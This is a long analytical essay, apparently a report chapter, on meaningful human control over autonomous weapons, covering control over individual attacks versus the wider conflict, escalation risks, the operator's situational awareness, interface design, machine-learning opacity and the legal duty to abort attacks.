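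During a war, control rests with the commander who uses the weapon in a particular attack, and afterwards with whoever investigates and punishes failures. Roff suggested that courts might treat the first advanced autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies train to find mines. Handlers who failed to train or look after their animals properly would be held responsible for neglecting their duty.

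Roff and Moyes's three layers (*ante bellum*, *in bello* and *post bellum*) are narrower than their Latin names suggest. The first covers how a weapon comes to exist but not the decision to start the war, and the last covers blame but not the terms of peace. A state could therefore do well on all three while fighting a war of aggression.

Roff and Moyes accepted that people must also exercise control at the operational and strategic levels, but not as a substitute for control over attacks.

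### Four combinations

Control over attacks and control over the conflict can each exist without the other, as these invented examples show.

| | People control the course of the conflict | People do not control the course of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **People judge each attack** | A pilot bombs a compound that staff have examined, in a campaign with a limited aim that the government can halt overnight | Two states trade air strikes over a disputed border; officers approve each one, but every reply provokes a bigger reply and neither government can find a way to stop |
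| **People do not judge each attack** | A government sends tank-hunting munitions over a province for 12 hours, against rebels with a few captured tanks and no means of widening the war, then ends the operation as planned | Two swarms of armed drones patrol close together in a crisis; one mistakes a sudden turn for an attack, and both open fire before anyone can react |

In the operation against the rebels, the government gets the short, limited war it wanted, but this does not protect a farmer whose tractor a munition misidentifies as a tank. In the border conflict, the two countries may end up in a war that neither chose, even if every strike satisfies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

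### Two hundred approved strikes

Suppose that the officers in the border example approve 200 strikes, each with a 0.5% chance of setting off a serious escalation, such as an attack on the enemy's capital. If the strikes are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 63%.

Each officer could truthfully say they accepted a risk of 0.5%, which might be reasonable for an important target, but nobody agreed to the combined risk of 63%. The law does little to address this problem, because a 0.5% contribution to the danger of a wider war is hard to weigh in a judgement of proportionality.

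The 0.5% is invented, and the real figure would be very hard to measure in a crisis. At 0.1% per strike, the total falls to about 18%. The calculation also assumes that every strike carries the same risk. An enemy might tolerate the first 100 strikes and then lose patience. If the risk were 0.5% per strike for the first 100 and 1% for the second 100, the total would be about 78%.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the only danger is crossing a secret red line. The first strike has a 0.5% chance of crossing it, and if it doesn't, no later strike will. The total risk from all 200 strikes would then be only 0.5%, so the 63% figure should not be read as a forecast. But approving strikes one at a time does not limit their combined risk unless someone knows how the risks are related and keeps count.

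### Forces that react to each other

In that calculation, a person at least considers every strike. Autonomous forces could add dangers that no approving officer sees. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the military value of speed gives both sides a reason to leave more to software, because a force that has to wait for a person to think, or for a signal to travel, may lose to one that does not.

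The drone swarms in the table are based on their main example. During a severe crisis, two swarms operate close to each other, and each side's software has a split second to respond to signs of attack by evading or shooting back. A swarm that responds too slowly may be destroyed before it can fire. Sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or an ordinary malfunction could start the shooting. Neither side could rehearse this encounter, because rivals do not share their combat software.

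Civilian computer programs have already interacted in ways that their owners did not intend. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices on the New York Stock Exchange collapsed. Circuit breakers that the market's overseers had set up in advance suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that hostile states have no higher authority that could set up such a safeguard.

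These examples show that the danger is plausible, but not how likely it is. The booksellers apparently had no check on absurd prices, and nobody bought the book. An armed force would try much harder to limit when its drones may fire. However, a drone that waits for a second sign of attack, or for a person's permission, loses some of the speed that made autonomy attractive. Each side would also worry that the other had set its drones to wait less.

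During the Cold War, people had time to stop an escalation. Bombers needed hours to reach their targets, and ballistic missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes. On several occasions, staff used that time to discover that an apparent nuclear attack was sunlight on clouds or a training tape loaded by accident. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) describes how, in 1983, the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite's warning of several American missile launches. He followed a gut feeling, found the supposed attack odd and did not fully trust the warning system.

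This is good evidence that people can stop a mistake from spreading, but weaker evidence of how reliably they do so, because a single failure might have started a nuclear war and left few people to study it. People can also escalate a conflict through misjudgement or through anger, which machines do not feel. Sauer's case rests on the narrower claim that people can recognise a situation nobody planned for, while current machines perform well only in the kinds of situation engineers have prepared them for.

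Sauer also cites a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published in 2020. Players set simulated forces to "full auto" to show the enemy their resolve. In one case the forces reacted violently to a situation nobody had anticipated, although the players did not intend to use force. The players had carried out a strategic decision by giving up control over individual acts of force, and so they also lost control of what they signalled to the enemy. We cannot infer from one incident in a game how often this would happen in a real crisis.

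Other arguments about escalation rely even more on imagined crises. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys constructed five scenarios in which autonomous weapons might affect a confrontation between the United States and an adversary. Such scenarios help planners find problems but cannot show how likely those problems are.

Some of the technology for faster warfare already exists. At the 2019 Dubai Airshow, the head of the US Air Force presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite found the ship, surveillance and command aircraft received the data, and a destroyer was assigned to fire a missile. The decision to fire was the only one left to a person. Sauer fears that armed forces will eventually remove this person to gain speed, and so lose the chance that someone like Petrov will notice a mistake. Keeping the person would help only if they had the time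 and inclination to question the machines' information.

Escalation can also be deliberate. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to make a surprise attack more tempting, since they are cheap, put no crew at risk and can overwhelm a defence from several directions. The danger would be greatest if swarms threatened nuclear forces. Drones might search for mobile missile launchers, and the US Navy has tested an unmanned ship, Sea Hunter, that can follow submarines. Experts disagree about whether such vessels could make nuclear-armed submarines easy to find, but a government might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early if it merely feared losing its ability to retaliate.

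Most of this reasoning assumes that the two opponents have similar weapons. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the escalation they describe would not occur if one side had no autonomous weapons, as with the rebels in the earlier example. Many of today's conflicts therefore require a different argument for human control.

### Who writes the target list

A machine could influence the direction of a war without firing a weapon. In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Roff (2014) complained that the debate concentrated on whether robots could spare civilians and neglected how armed forces choose military objectives. Drawing up a target list is a strategic task, because the choice of targets reflects what an armed force is trying to achieve. In Roff's view, handing this task to a machine would undermine the existing command structure and leave people with little to do.

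Suppose a government wants to stop an invading army at a river. Its staff ask a program to rank targets by military value, and the program puts power stations above bridges because losing the power stations would disrupt more of the enemy's activity. Officers then examine each power station carefully, reject some and approve the rest. The government has now begun a campaign against the enemy's electricity supply that no minister or general chose, even though officers judged every strike.

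The program has taken over the analysis and ranking of targets, which UNIDIR's framework places at the operational level. Each officer judges only whether a single target, such as a power station, is a lawful objective, so the officers can catch a bad target more easily than a bad list. Someone has to compare the whole list with the government's aim to notice the change in strategy.

Roff's objection applies to machines that help decide what to attack. It is a weak objection to a Phalanx defending its ship, or to a Harpy that a commander launches as part of a plan people have made.

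The law and ethics of going to war require that the harm a war does not outweigh the good it can achieve. Roff (2015), in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, argued that fighting with autonomous weapons would make a peaceful settlement so much harder to reach that even a clear case of self-defence against an unjust aggressor would not justify a war fought with them.

This conclusion is very demanding, since it could forbid a weaker state from using the weapons most likely to save it. It also depends on a prediction about how enemies would respond. An aggressor that has lost only machines might find it easier to negotiate than one mourning its soldiers. Still, Roff is right that people who choose weapons should ask how the choice will affect prospects for peace, a question that does not arise when they consider one attack at a time.

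### Control over going to war

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied how people interact with machines for more than three decades, wants to widen the idea of control much further. In 2016 she told CCW delegates that autonomous weapons could not obey the rule of distinction, because nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. She still holds this view, but in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), she argues that the debate takes too much for granted by asking only how people should control weapons once a war has begun.

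Suchman argues that a person's power to act responsibly depends on the whole arrangement of people and machines around them, including how much time it gives them to think. That arrangement is part of a military institution, and political and economic interests partly determine when the institution fights. If human control matters, she sees no reason to limit it to the weapon system. She includes "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted" among the people who should have a say. She suggests that control might even include refusing to deploy a weapon because the war is illegal.

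Her example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, leaked a memo in which the agency's American counterpart asked for help monitoring the private communications of UN delegates for anything that might help the United States win support for a Security Council resolution. *The Observer* published the story on 2 March 2003. Gun had hoped to stop the war, but the invasion went ahead despite huge protests around the world.

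The British authorities charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use the disclosure of documents to put the war's legality on trial. No court ruled on her planned defence that she had acted out of necessity to prevent loss of life. Suchman concludes that meaningful control requires institutions that can hold governments to account for starting wars as well as for how they fight them. She also wants to dismantle the structures that profit from keeping wars going.

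A better rule on human control of air defences might have saved the pilots whom the Patriot system killed in the same war, but it would not have affected the decision to invade.

The example also shows two kinds of control over a conflict. Political leaders in Washington and London chose this war, set its aims and gave the orders, which is control in the sense of UNIDIR's framework. Suchman finds that the public lacked control over those leaders. The war did have formal democratic approval, as the US Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002 and the House of Commons voted for it in March 2003. Her argument therefore depends on a demanding standard of democratic control, in which voters and legislators have truthful information and some means of stopping a war based on false evidence. That standard is reasonable, though few wars in history would have met it.

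### What a wider rule would lose

Lawyers could object that such a broad idea of control would be hard to turn into a rule. The duty to take precautions falls on identifiable people and concerns a particular act. An investigator can ask what a commander knew at the time and what else they could feasibly have done. If everyone in whose name a state fights shares responsibility for control, it is unclear whom a court should question.

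Roff and Moyes wrote before Suchman made her argument, but their fear that states would stretch the meaning of "attack" supports this objection. A government could exploit a broad idea of human control in the same way, by citing a vote in parliament as proof that people controlled everything its weapons did afterwards.

Another reason to keep the questions apart is that humanitarian law binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. If an illegal war made every use of a weapon by the aggressor uncontrolled and therefore unlawful, the aggressor's soldiers could not comply with the law and would have less reason to spare civilians.

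Suchman answers part of this objection. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, she warns that precise rules and precise weapons can make war look clean and manageable, and so easier to accept. She also calls arms control essential and the demand for human control over autonomous weapons vital, so she is not asking governments to give up attack-level rules. The objection is a good reason to keep her wider demand out of the clause that contains those rules, but not to reject the demand, which governments could meet through war-powers laws, public inquiries or stronger international courts.

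### Whether one kind of control can replace the other

Control over individual attacks and control over the wider conflict are both necessary, because neither can make up for the lack of the other. A government that fights for limited aims and stops on time may still kill people whom nobody had considered, and the law requires a judgement about each attack however well the government manages the war. Careful officers cannot make up for missing control over the conflict, because none of them sees the total risk or has the authority to end the fighting.

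Control over individual attacks and control over the wider conflict depend on each other. Leaders decide how fast a campaign moves and how many targets their staff must examine in a day, and so how much thought each attack receives. Requiring people to approve attacks also gives leaders chances to intervene. If each of 200 strikes needs its own approval, an order to pause can take effect before the next one, but if software launches all 200 within a minute, the order may arrive after the last launch.

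Leaders could connect the two by setting a threshold for escalation, similar to the casualty threshold in UNIDIR's framework, and requiring commanders to come back for permission after a fixed number of strikes. With the figures used earlier and a limit of 50 strikes, the risk would have reached about 22% by the first review. The government could then decide whether the other 150 strikes were worth it. It would have to consider how the enemy had reacted so far, which no officer approving a single strike can judge.

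## What the operator must know, and when

People who approve a strike control it only if they know what they are approving. Article 36, ICRAC, and Horowitz and Scharre all accepted this but disagreed about how much a person has to know. They also listed several kinds of knowledge together, though different people may hold them and they go out of date at different speeds.

### The parts of awareness

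Engineers who study how people work with machines call this knowledge situational awareness. In Mica Endsley's standard account from 1995, it has three stages: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean for one's aims, and anticipating what will happen next. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) gives the example of a tactical commander who learns where the enemy's forces are and what they can do, works out how the arrival of certain aircraft affects the mission, and then predicts where and how those aircraft are likely to attack.

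The user of an autonomous weapon needs this awareness of the target, its surroundings, the weapon's limits, the weapon's current state and the purpose of the attack. The table gives invented examples for a loitering munition that searches for tanks.

| | Perceiving | Understanding | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | A drone films four tanks in a wood | They belong to a unit that is preparing to advance | They will probably move at dusk |
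| **Surroundings** | There is a farm inside the search area | The munition could mistake the farm's harvester for a tank | The harvest will resume in the morning |
| **Weapon's limits** | Test reports list more errors in fog | Fog hides the features that distinguish a tank from a harvester | The munition will be unreliable if the forecast fog arrives |
| **Weapon's present state** | The munition has lost its satellite signal | The enemy is probably jamming it | It may drift out of the search area |
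| **Purpose** | The orders are to delay the tanks while a town evacuates | Destroying them after the evacuation would achieve much less | The last buses will leave by three o'clock |

Someone can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. An operator may see the harvester clearly but mistake it for a tank. A commander may know that it is a harvester but forget that the farmer will start it again in the morning.

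The less precisely people specify a target, the more they need to know about how the weapon recognises one. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares a guided torpedo, a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The torpedo's crew can study the ship they have chosen. The people laying the mine have to know which other ships sound similar, and the unmanned vessel's operators have to know what its software classifies as a threat.

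The ICRC expects users to understand how the weapon's sensors work, which features trigger a strike, and how the weapon might fail or react to enemy deception. It compares this with what users of guided bombs already have to know. Smoke can interfere with a laser-guided bomb, and false satellite signals can mislead one that steers by GPS, so users need to know which guidance a bomb uses to judge an attack properly.

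### What the commander needs and what the operator needs

The commander who decides to use a weapon and the operator who watches it afterwards need different knowledge. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) calls them the deployer and the operator, and gives the deployer the main responsibility.

The commander needs to know the purpose of the attack, the weapon's limits and what the area is likely to contain while the weapon is active. Much of this knowledge is prediction, because the ICRC holds that the commander must judge every possible strike before activation.

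The operator needs to know what is happening now, including where the weapon is, whether it is working properly and what is near a possible target. The operator also needs to know what the commander assumed when approving the launch. Suppose the commander approved it because the police had closed a road. An operator who knows only the boundaries of the search area may mistake a bus on that road for ordinary traffic and not realise that it is a reason to call the commander. Commanders should therefore pass on their main assumptions along with their orders.

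Horowitz and Scharre do not think everyone involved needs the complete picture. Soldiers who storm a building, or a pilot who bombs a planned target, may rely on other people's decisions, provided they do not trust them blindly. This is realistic, but it can mean that no one person knows everything that matters. An engineer may know that the munition is unreliable in fog and a forecaster may know that fog is coming, but if neither knows what the other knows, someone else has to put the two facts together before the launch.

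### Full, adequate or enough to judge the law

Suppose a commander wants to shell a fuel depot 20 kilometres away. Drone footage from ten minutes ago shows no civilians nearby, but the drone has since left.

ICRAC's standard of "full contextual and situational awareness" would rule out this attack, because the commander could not perceive and react to changes at the depot. Article 36's standard of "adequate" information would probably allow it, because the commander knows the area, the reason for choosing the depot, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the shells. Horowitz and Scharre would allow it if the commander knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.

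Horowitz and Scharre prefer "adequate" to "full" information, and present their test as an explanation of how much is adequate. But their test and Article 36's 2013 list can still lead to different results. Like the Harpy, a munition that searches for tanks may fail the 2013 list, because nobody can explain the choice of a target that it has not yet found. Its commander might still know enough to be satisfied that any strike in the area would be lawful. Horowitz and Scharre's test also includes knowledge of how the weapon works, which the 2013 list did not mention. Article 36 added it in 2016, when it asked for accurate information on the technology, the intended outcome and the context of use.

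Lawfulness is the most practical of the three standards because commanders already have to judge it. The amount of information it requires varies, however, because the law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on their equipment. A commander with no drones may lawfully attack on the basis of older reports than a commander with several drones could. The standard therefore becomes stricter as sensors improve.

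This brings Horowitz and Scharre closer to ICRAC than they may appear. The ICRC says that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If the drone could easily have stayed over the depot, the commander may have had a legal duty to keep it there. ICRAC would require live information even where no one could obtain it, and that requirement is much harder to defend.

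A purely legal standard also has a gap, because an attack may remain lawful after it has lost most of its purpose. For example, the enemy unit that needed the fuel may have started to withdraw. If human control is meant to preserve moral responsibility as well as compliance with the law, the commander should know about such changes too.

A single standard may not suit every weapon. ICRAC later published a more flexible approach in a working paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019). They proposed "if-then" rules, under which the type of human control the law requires would depend on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it performs its tasks. Under such rules, the operator of a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea could need to know much less than the operator of a munition that searches for vehicles to attack near a town.

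### The catapult objection

Horowitz and Scharre use the catapult to illustrate that people have long fought without live knowledge of the target area. A crew that hurls a stone over a city wall cannot see who is behind it. If control required full awareness, hardly any army would ever have controlled its artillery, and the standard would not distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones.

The objection is convincing against the word "full", but less so as a reason to treat a weapon that searches for hours like a stone that flies for seconds. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that control over a projectile depends on how long a decision takes to have its effect and on what could change in the meantime. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull. The archer cannot know what the wind will do next, but the arrow lands so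 soon that the conditions at release are a good guide.

Devitt also considers a child who walks into a building after someone has launched a weapon at it. For most of history, people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, because the attackers acted as well as they could on what they knew. This excuse is much weaker for a commander who sends a munition to search a farming district for six hours. People are bound to move around in that time, so the commander should expect their arrival.

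The stone also lands roughly where the crew aimed it, unlike a weapon that searches for its own target. According to Puscas, hours, days or even weeks may pass between activation and the use of force.

Horowitz and Scharre could answer that long delays are not new either. A cruise missile may fly for more than an hour, and a sea mine may wait for months. But the people who launch a cruise missile at a building can study it and its daily routine beforehand. Sea mines are a better comparison, and states have long thought that these mines need special rules. The ICRC points out that a 1907 convention required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

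Devitt also raises the possibility that the weapon itself could detect the child and turn away. In its last few seconds of flight, a munition with a good camera might capture more information about the building than its commander ever had. This could save lives, but only if the software recognises the child, and the commander would need to know how reliably it does so.

### How quickly a clear site stops being clear

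Suppose a commander confirms that no civilians are at a site. Civilians arrive there at random times, on average once every two hours. The chance that no civilians have arrived *t* hours later is e^(−*t*/2), where e is about 2.718.

| Time since the last check | Chance that no civilian has arrived |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 13 minutes | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 61% |
| 2 hours | 37% |
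| 6 hours | 5% |

The chance that the site is still clear falls to half after 83 minutes, although the average wait is about two hours. A few very long waits raise the average, so a commander who relies on it might overestimate how long the site will stay clear.

The information a commander has at launch is almost as good as a live view if the shell lands within a minute, but the same information is nearly useless if the munition strikes six hours later.

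The result depends on how civilians behave, and the table assumes that they arrive independently and at a constant rate. If each visitor leaves after half an hour on average, the chance that the site is empty never falls much below 78%. If people come only for a market that opens at eight o'clock, a commander who knows this can be almost certain that the site is empty at seven and full at nine. Knowing the local routine can therefore be more useful than a recent photograph.

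The problem is worse when a weapon might strike in several places. If the search area contains ten such sites and visitors stay once they arrive, the chance that all ten are still clear after half an hour is about 8%. The ICRC's rule that a commander must foresee every possible strike is hard to satisfy in such an area, even for a short operation.

The age of the information when the weapon strikes matters, not how long the weapon has been flying. If an operator sees on a live feed that the site is clear one minute before the strike, the chance that it will still be clear when the weapon hits is back to 99%, even if the weapon has been in the air for six hours.

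### Awareness at launch and awareness throughout

People who decide early have more time to think but worse information. Van Diggelen and colleagues call early decisions prior control and late ones real-time control. They recommend making as many of the moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. In the depot example, staff could decide in advance how much civilian harm they would accept, so that the operator would only have to check whether anyone has arrived.

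Some facts need checking more often than others. A weapon's sensors usually have the same weaknesses throughout a flight. A tank remains a military objective almost anywhere, but a civilian lorry carrying enemy soldiers may be one for only a few hours. The people near a target may change within minutes, and an attack may lose its purpose if a commander elsewhere agrees to a truce.

The operator's knowledge of the situation at launch could be enough for a short attack on a warship in an empty stretch of sea, as long as the commander can predict how the weapon will behave. It is rarely enough for a long search in a place where civilians come and go. There, someone needs to keep checking the facts that change quickly, or the commander has to prevent them from changing, for example by closing the roads.

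The law supports the same conclusion. The ICRC infers from the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful that instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own. That duty protects the people at the site only if someone is watching for changes that would make the attack unlawful and someone can stop the weapon in time.

### Kwik's five elements

In Kwik's 2022 framework, awareness supports the rest of human control. Kwik reviewed statements on meaningful human control that governments, organisations and scholars had made between 2013 and 2021. He took the six recurring elements that Amanda Eklund had found in a 2020 study and rearranged them into five, in the order a commander would deal with them.

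The first element is awareness, which includes knowledge of the weapon, its environment and how the two will affect each other. Kwik compares this last kind of knowledge to an artillery officer's knowledge of how wind affects a mortar round.

The commander uses this knowledge to choose a weapon, a step military planners call weaponeering. Kwik considers the option of rejecting an autonomous weapon a commander's most powerful form of control. A commander who decides to use one can control the context, for example by restricting its targets, area or operating time, or by keeping people away.

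Awareness and control of the context together produce the fourth element, predictability. A commander who knows that a munition confuses harvesters with tanks, and uses it only in an area without farms, can predict its strikes much better than a commander who lacks that knowledge and doesn't restrict the area.

The last element is accountability. To blame someone fairly for a wrongful strike, investigators generally have to show what that person knew and how they caused the harm. Awareness and prediction give the commander the required knowledge, and the commander causes the strike by choosing the weapon and setting its limits. Kwik believes this closes the accountability gap, because a commander who met all the earlier conditions could no longer claim ignorance or blame the machine.

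The framework explains why the items on the earlier lists belong together. It also shows that a commander who doesn't fully understand a weapon can compensate, up to a point, by using it within much tighter limits. But the commander has to know roughly what could go wrong to choose the right limits. Confining a munition to an area without farms, for example, helps only if harvesters are what confuses it. Kwik cites a 2021 article in which he and Tom van Engers argued that a commander could not lawfully use a weapon whose workings were too opaque to understand.

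His answer to the accountability gap is incomplete. It would hold a commander accountable for being reckless or failing to ask obvious questions. If a careful commander makes a reasonable prediction and the weapon still hits a school, the framework identifies who decided to use it but doesn't establish that the commander deserves blame.

Kwik also gave every statement in his review equal weight, whether it came from a government or a single scholar. The framework is therefore a good summary of what people have asked for, but not necessarily of what the law requires. He left open whether commanders always need a live link to the weapon, because his sources disagreed too sharply.

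### What an interface must show

After launch, an operator usually depends on screens, alarms and controls for nearly everything they know about a distant weapon. According to Puscas, these interfaces should let the operator observe the weapon's status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does.

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons set similar requirements. The interface had to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them traceable feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

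A live video of the target would give the operator only part of the necessary information. The operator also has to see which mode the weapon is in, which tasks it is performing by itself and whether conditions are close to the limits of what it can handle. Some designers want the software to alert the operator when it needs help or cannot identify something. Showing the age of each piece of information would also be useful, since a map marked "no civilians" is unreliable if the last check was six hours ago.

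In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Puscas attributes the crew's mistake partly to an overly complex display, which made them think the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was not. In Endsley's terms, the crew perceived the aircraft but misunderstood what it was doing, and so expected an attack.

Many specialists disagree with making displays as simple as possible, because a simple screen can hide how complicated a situation is. A single green light for "target confirmed" would be easy to read, but it would leave the operator little better off than the person with the light bulb. The operator needs to see why the software has identified a tank and what else the object might be.

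An operator can have too much information to take in. One way to choose what to show is to start with the operator's task. Researchers who studied reconnaissance drone operators found that the operators wanted to point the camera where the mission required, not to control the aircraft's every movement. Designers responded with interfaces that left out direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. Similarly, an operator who supervises a weapon would need the facts that could change the decision to strike more than a complete account of how the engine is running.

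Much of the research behind this advice comes from studies of cars, air traffic control and older automated systems, and from interviews with specialists. It is a reasonable guide to what operators need to see, but even a well-designed screen cannot ensure that they keep paying attention to it.

### What machine learning makes hard to know

Machine-learning software learns to recognise targets from examples instead of following rules engineers wrote. Often even its developers cannot explain why it classified a particular object as a tank. This makes it hard for a commander to understand the weapon's limits, and for an operator to tell whether the weapon is working properly.

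Kwik retells a well-known story about a program that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones very accurately but was actually distinguishing sunny skies from cloudy ones. The story may be a legend, but the problem it illustrates is real, because good test results do not show which features the software relies on.

If a recognition program makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%, but only in conditions like those of the tests. If all the enemy tanks in the tests stood under cloudy skies, the developers would learn almost nothing about how the program would perform on a sunny day.

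Designers can make such software easier to understand by showing what it is doing in real time, which Puscas calls transparency, or by explaining afterwards why it produced a certain result, which she calls explainability. Operators are more likely to have time for real-time information during an attack, but later explanations can still help them predict what the weapon will do next time. However, the tools that produce these explanations are not always reliable, and a plausible but wrong explanation could make an operator trust the weapon too much.

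Predicting the weapon's behaviour becomes harder still if the software keeps learning during use. The situation on the ground, the software and the operator's idea of how the software works may then all change at once. An operator who trained on last month's version may expect the weapon to behave in ways it no longer does. Kwik suggests that commanders could switch this learning off when they need the weapon to be predictable.

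In October 2025, the ICRC took a much stricter position. It argued that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is equivalent to firing blindly, and that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. It expects many weapons that use machine learning to have this problem, especially if their behaviour can change after an attack has begun. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, because their users could predict the group's behaviour only as a range of probabilities.

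The ICRC's argument is strongest for software that changes during an attack, because earlier tests cannot cover the changed version. It is weaker for fixed software, since commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery and can predict many things they cannot fully explain. If a fixed program has performed well in thousands of realistic tests, a commander may have good grounds to use it in the same conditions. A reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* nevertheless thought Kwik might have underestimated the difficulty of these "black boxes".

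An explanation of how a weapon identifies targets matters most when conditions differ from the tests, as they often do in war. Commanders who know only a program's success rate cannot tell which differences matter, but if they know that it recognises tanks by their tracks and turrets, they can guess that deep mud or camouflage nets may confuse it. The ICRC wants lawyers to review a weapon again whenever learning changes how it selects or strikes targets. Commanders and operators would also need to hear about such changes, because experience with the old version may mislead them about the new one.

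## The ability to stop an attack

An operator who sees a bus drive up to the target can act on that knowledge only while the weapon can still be stopped. ICRAC wanted every attack to include a means of stopping it. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately left this requirement out of their definition, and Roff and Moyes asked for a weaker one. They disagree partly because "stop" can refer to several different actions.

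### Five forms of intervention

| Form | What must work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing approval:** nothing happens unless a person agrees | A sensor that shows the target; a person with the time and authority to say no | The picture is wrong, or the person agrees out of habit |
| **Vetoing within a time window:** the strike goes ahead unless a person objects | The sensor, a prompt alert, a link to the weapon and the person's attention, all before the deadline | A late alert, a lost link or a distracted person lets the strike proceed |
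| **Aborting in flight:** the munition breaks off or becomes harmless | A view of the target after launch, a data link and a munition that can still turn away | The enemy jams the link, or the munition is too close |
| **Redirecting:** the munition goes somewhere else | Everything an abort needs, and a safe or lawful alternative | Nobody has checked the new destination |
| **Switching off:** the system fires no more shots | A sign that something is wrong, a working control and permission to use it | Shots already in the air continue, and the system no longer protects anyone |

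If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, but a weapon subject to a veto does, even though the operator may use the same screen and button in both cases. A Reaper, for example, doesn't fire if its crew is unsure or loses contact with it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes systems that find and fire on targets automatically while their operators have only a time-restricted veto. If the veto window lasts 10 seconds and an operator needs 12 to understand the screen, that operator has no veto in practice.

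A crew that guides a bomb by laser can move the beam and steer the bomb into an empty field if the bomb is still high enough to get there. Redirecting a munition to another target is more demanding because someone has to verify the new target and consider who is near it, just as they did for the original.

The usual safeguard for automatic air defences is the ability to switch them off. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), points out that operators can shut down a system such as Patriot but may not realise that it is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong target. An off switch is therefore better at limiting the number of mistakes than at preventing the first one. Switching a system off also removes its protection, so a ship whose crew turns off the Phalanx to spare an airliner has no last defence against a missile.

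The person who notices a problem may not be able to stop the weapon. In the F-16 mission described earlier, news of the buses might have to pass from an analyst to a commander and then to the pilot before the pilot released the bombs. Armed forces can shorten this path by letting anyone involved call off a strike, even if only a senior officer may approve one. This makes sense when the worst result of an unnecessary abort is a missed target, but less so in missile defence, where it could mean losing a ship.

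### Why people want a way to stop

Careful planning cannot cover everything that may happen between launch and strike. Civilians may arrive, a truce may begin, or a vehicle's crew may climb out and surrender while a munition circles overhead. A commander cannot know at launch who will surrender an hour later, but an operator who is watching can see a surrender as it happens.

Attacks planned in a hurry are the most likely to need calling off. According to *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006), American assessments of likely civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 reportedly worked rather well for targets planned in advance. When targets appeared suddenly, there was no time to make precise enough assessments, and disproportionate bombing often followed. A recallable weapon would have given the staff a few more minutes to assess the harm. It might also have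 tempted them to launch before checking, which the law does not allow.

Machines also make mistakes, and an autonomous weapon can repeat the same mistake many times before someone stops it. The ability to intervene does not always prevent mistakes, however. Patriot operators can intervene, yet the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre considers the operators' incomplete understanding of how the system worked a major cause. Operators who misunderstand a system may not see any reason to stop it.

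Most autonomous weapons now in use would already meet a requirement that an operator be able to intervene. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception.

### Whether a duty to cancel implies a power to cancel

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or is specially protected, as a hospital is, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Quéguiner stresses that the article's precautions are binding standards of conduct, not just encouragement to good practice.

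The duties to verify targets and to choose weapons carefully fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and extend only to what is feasible, but the sentence on cancellation does not specify who must act or mention feasibility. The ICRC describes the cancellation duty less strictly, as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

The treaty's duty to stop an attack once people can see that it is unlawful plausibly lasts only as long as somebody can still stop it. On that reading, the sentence does not by itself require any weapon to have an abort function. A strict reading would support ICRAC, because an attacker who has made stopping impossible has arranged in advance to break the rule. That reading is less plausible because it would apply equally to artillery. No gun crew can recall a shell, and states that joined the protocol went on using artillery.

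The milder reading creates a perverse incentive. The problem has to "become apparent" to someone, so an attacker with no camera or data link would hardly ever have to cancel an attack, and an armed force could avoid the duty by buying weapons that have neither.

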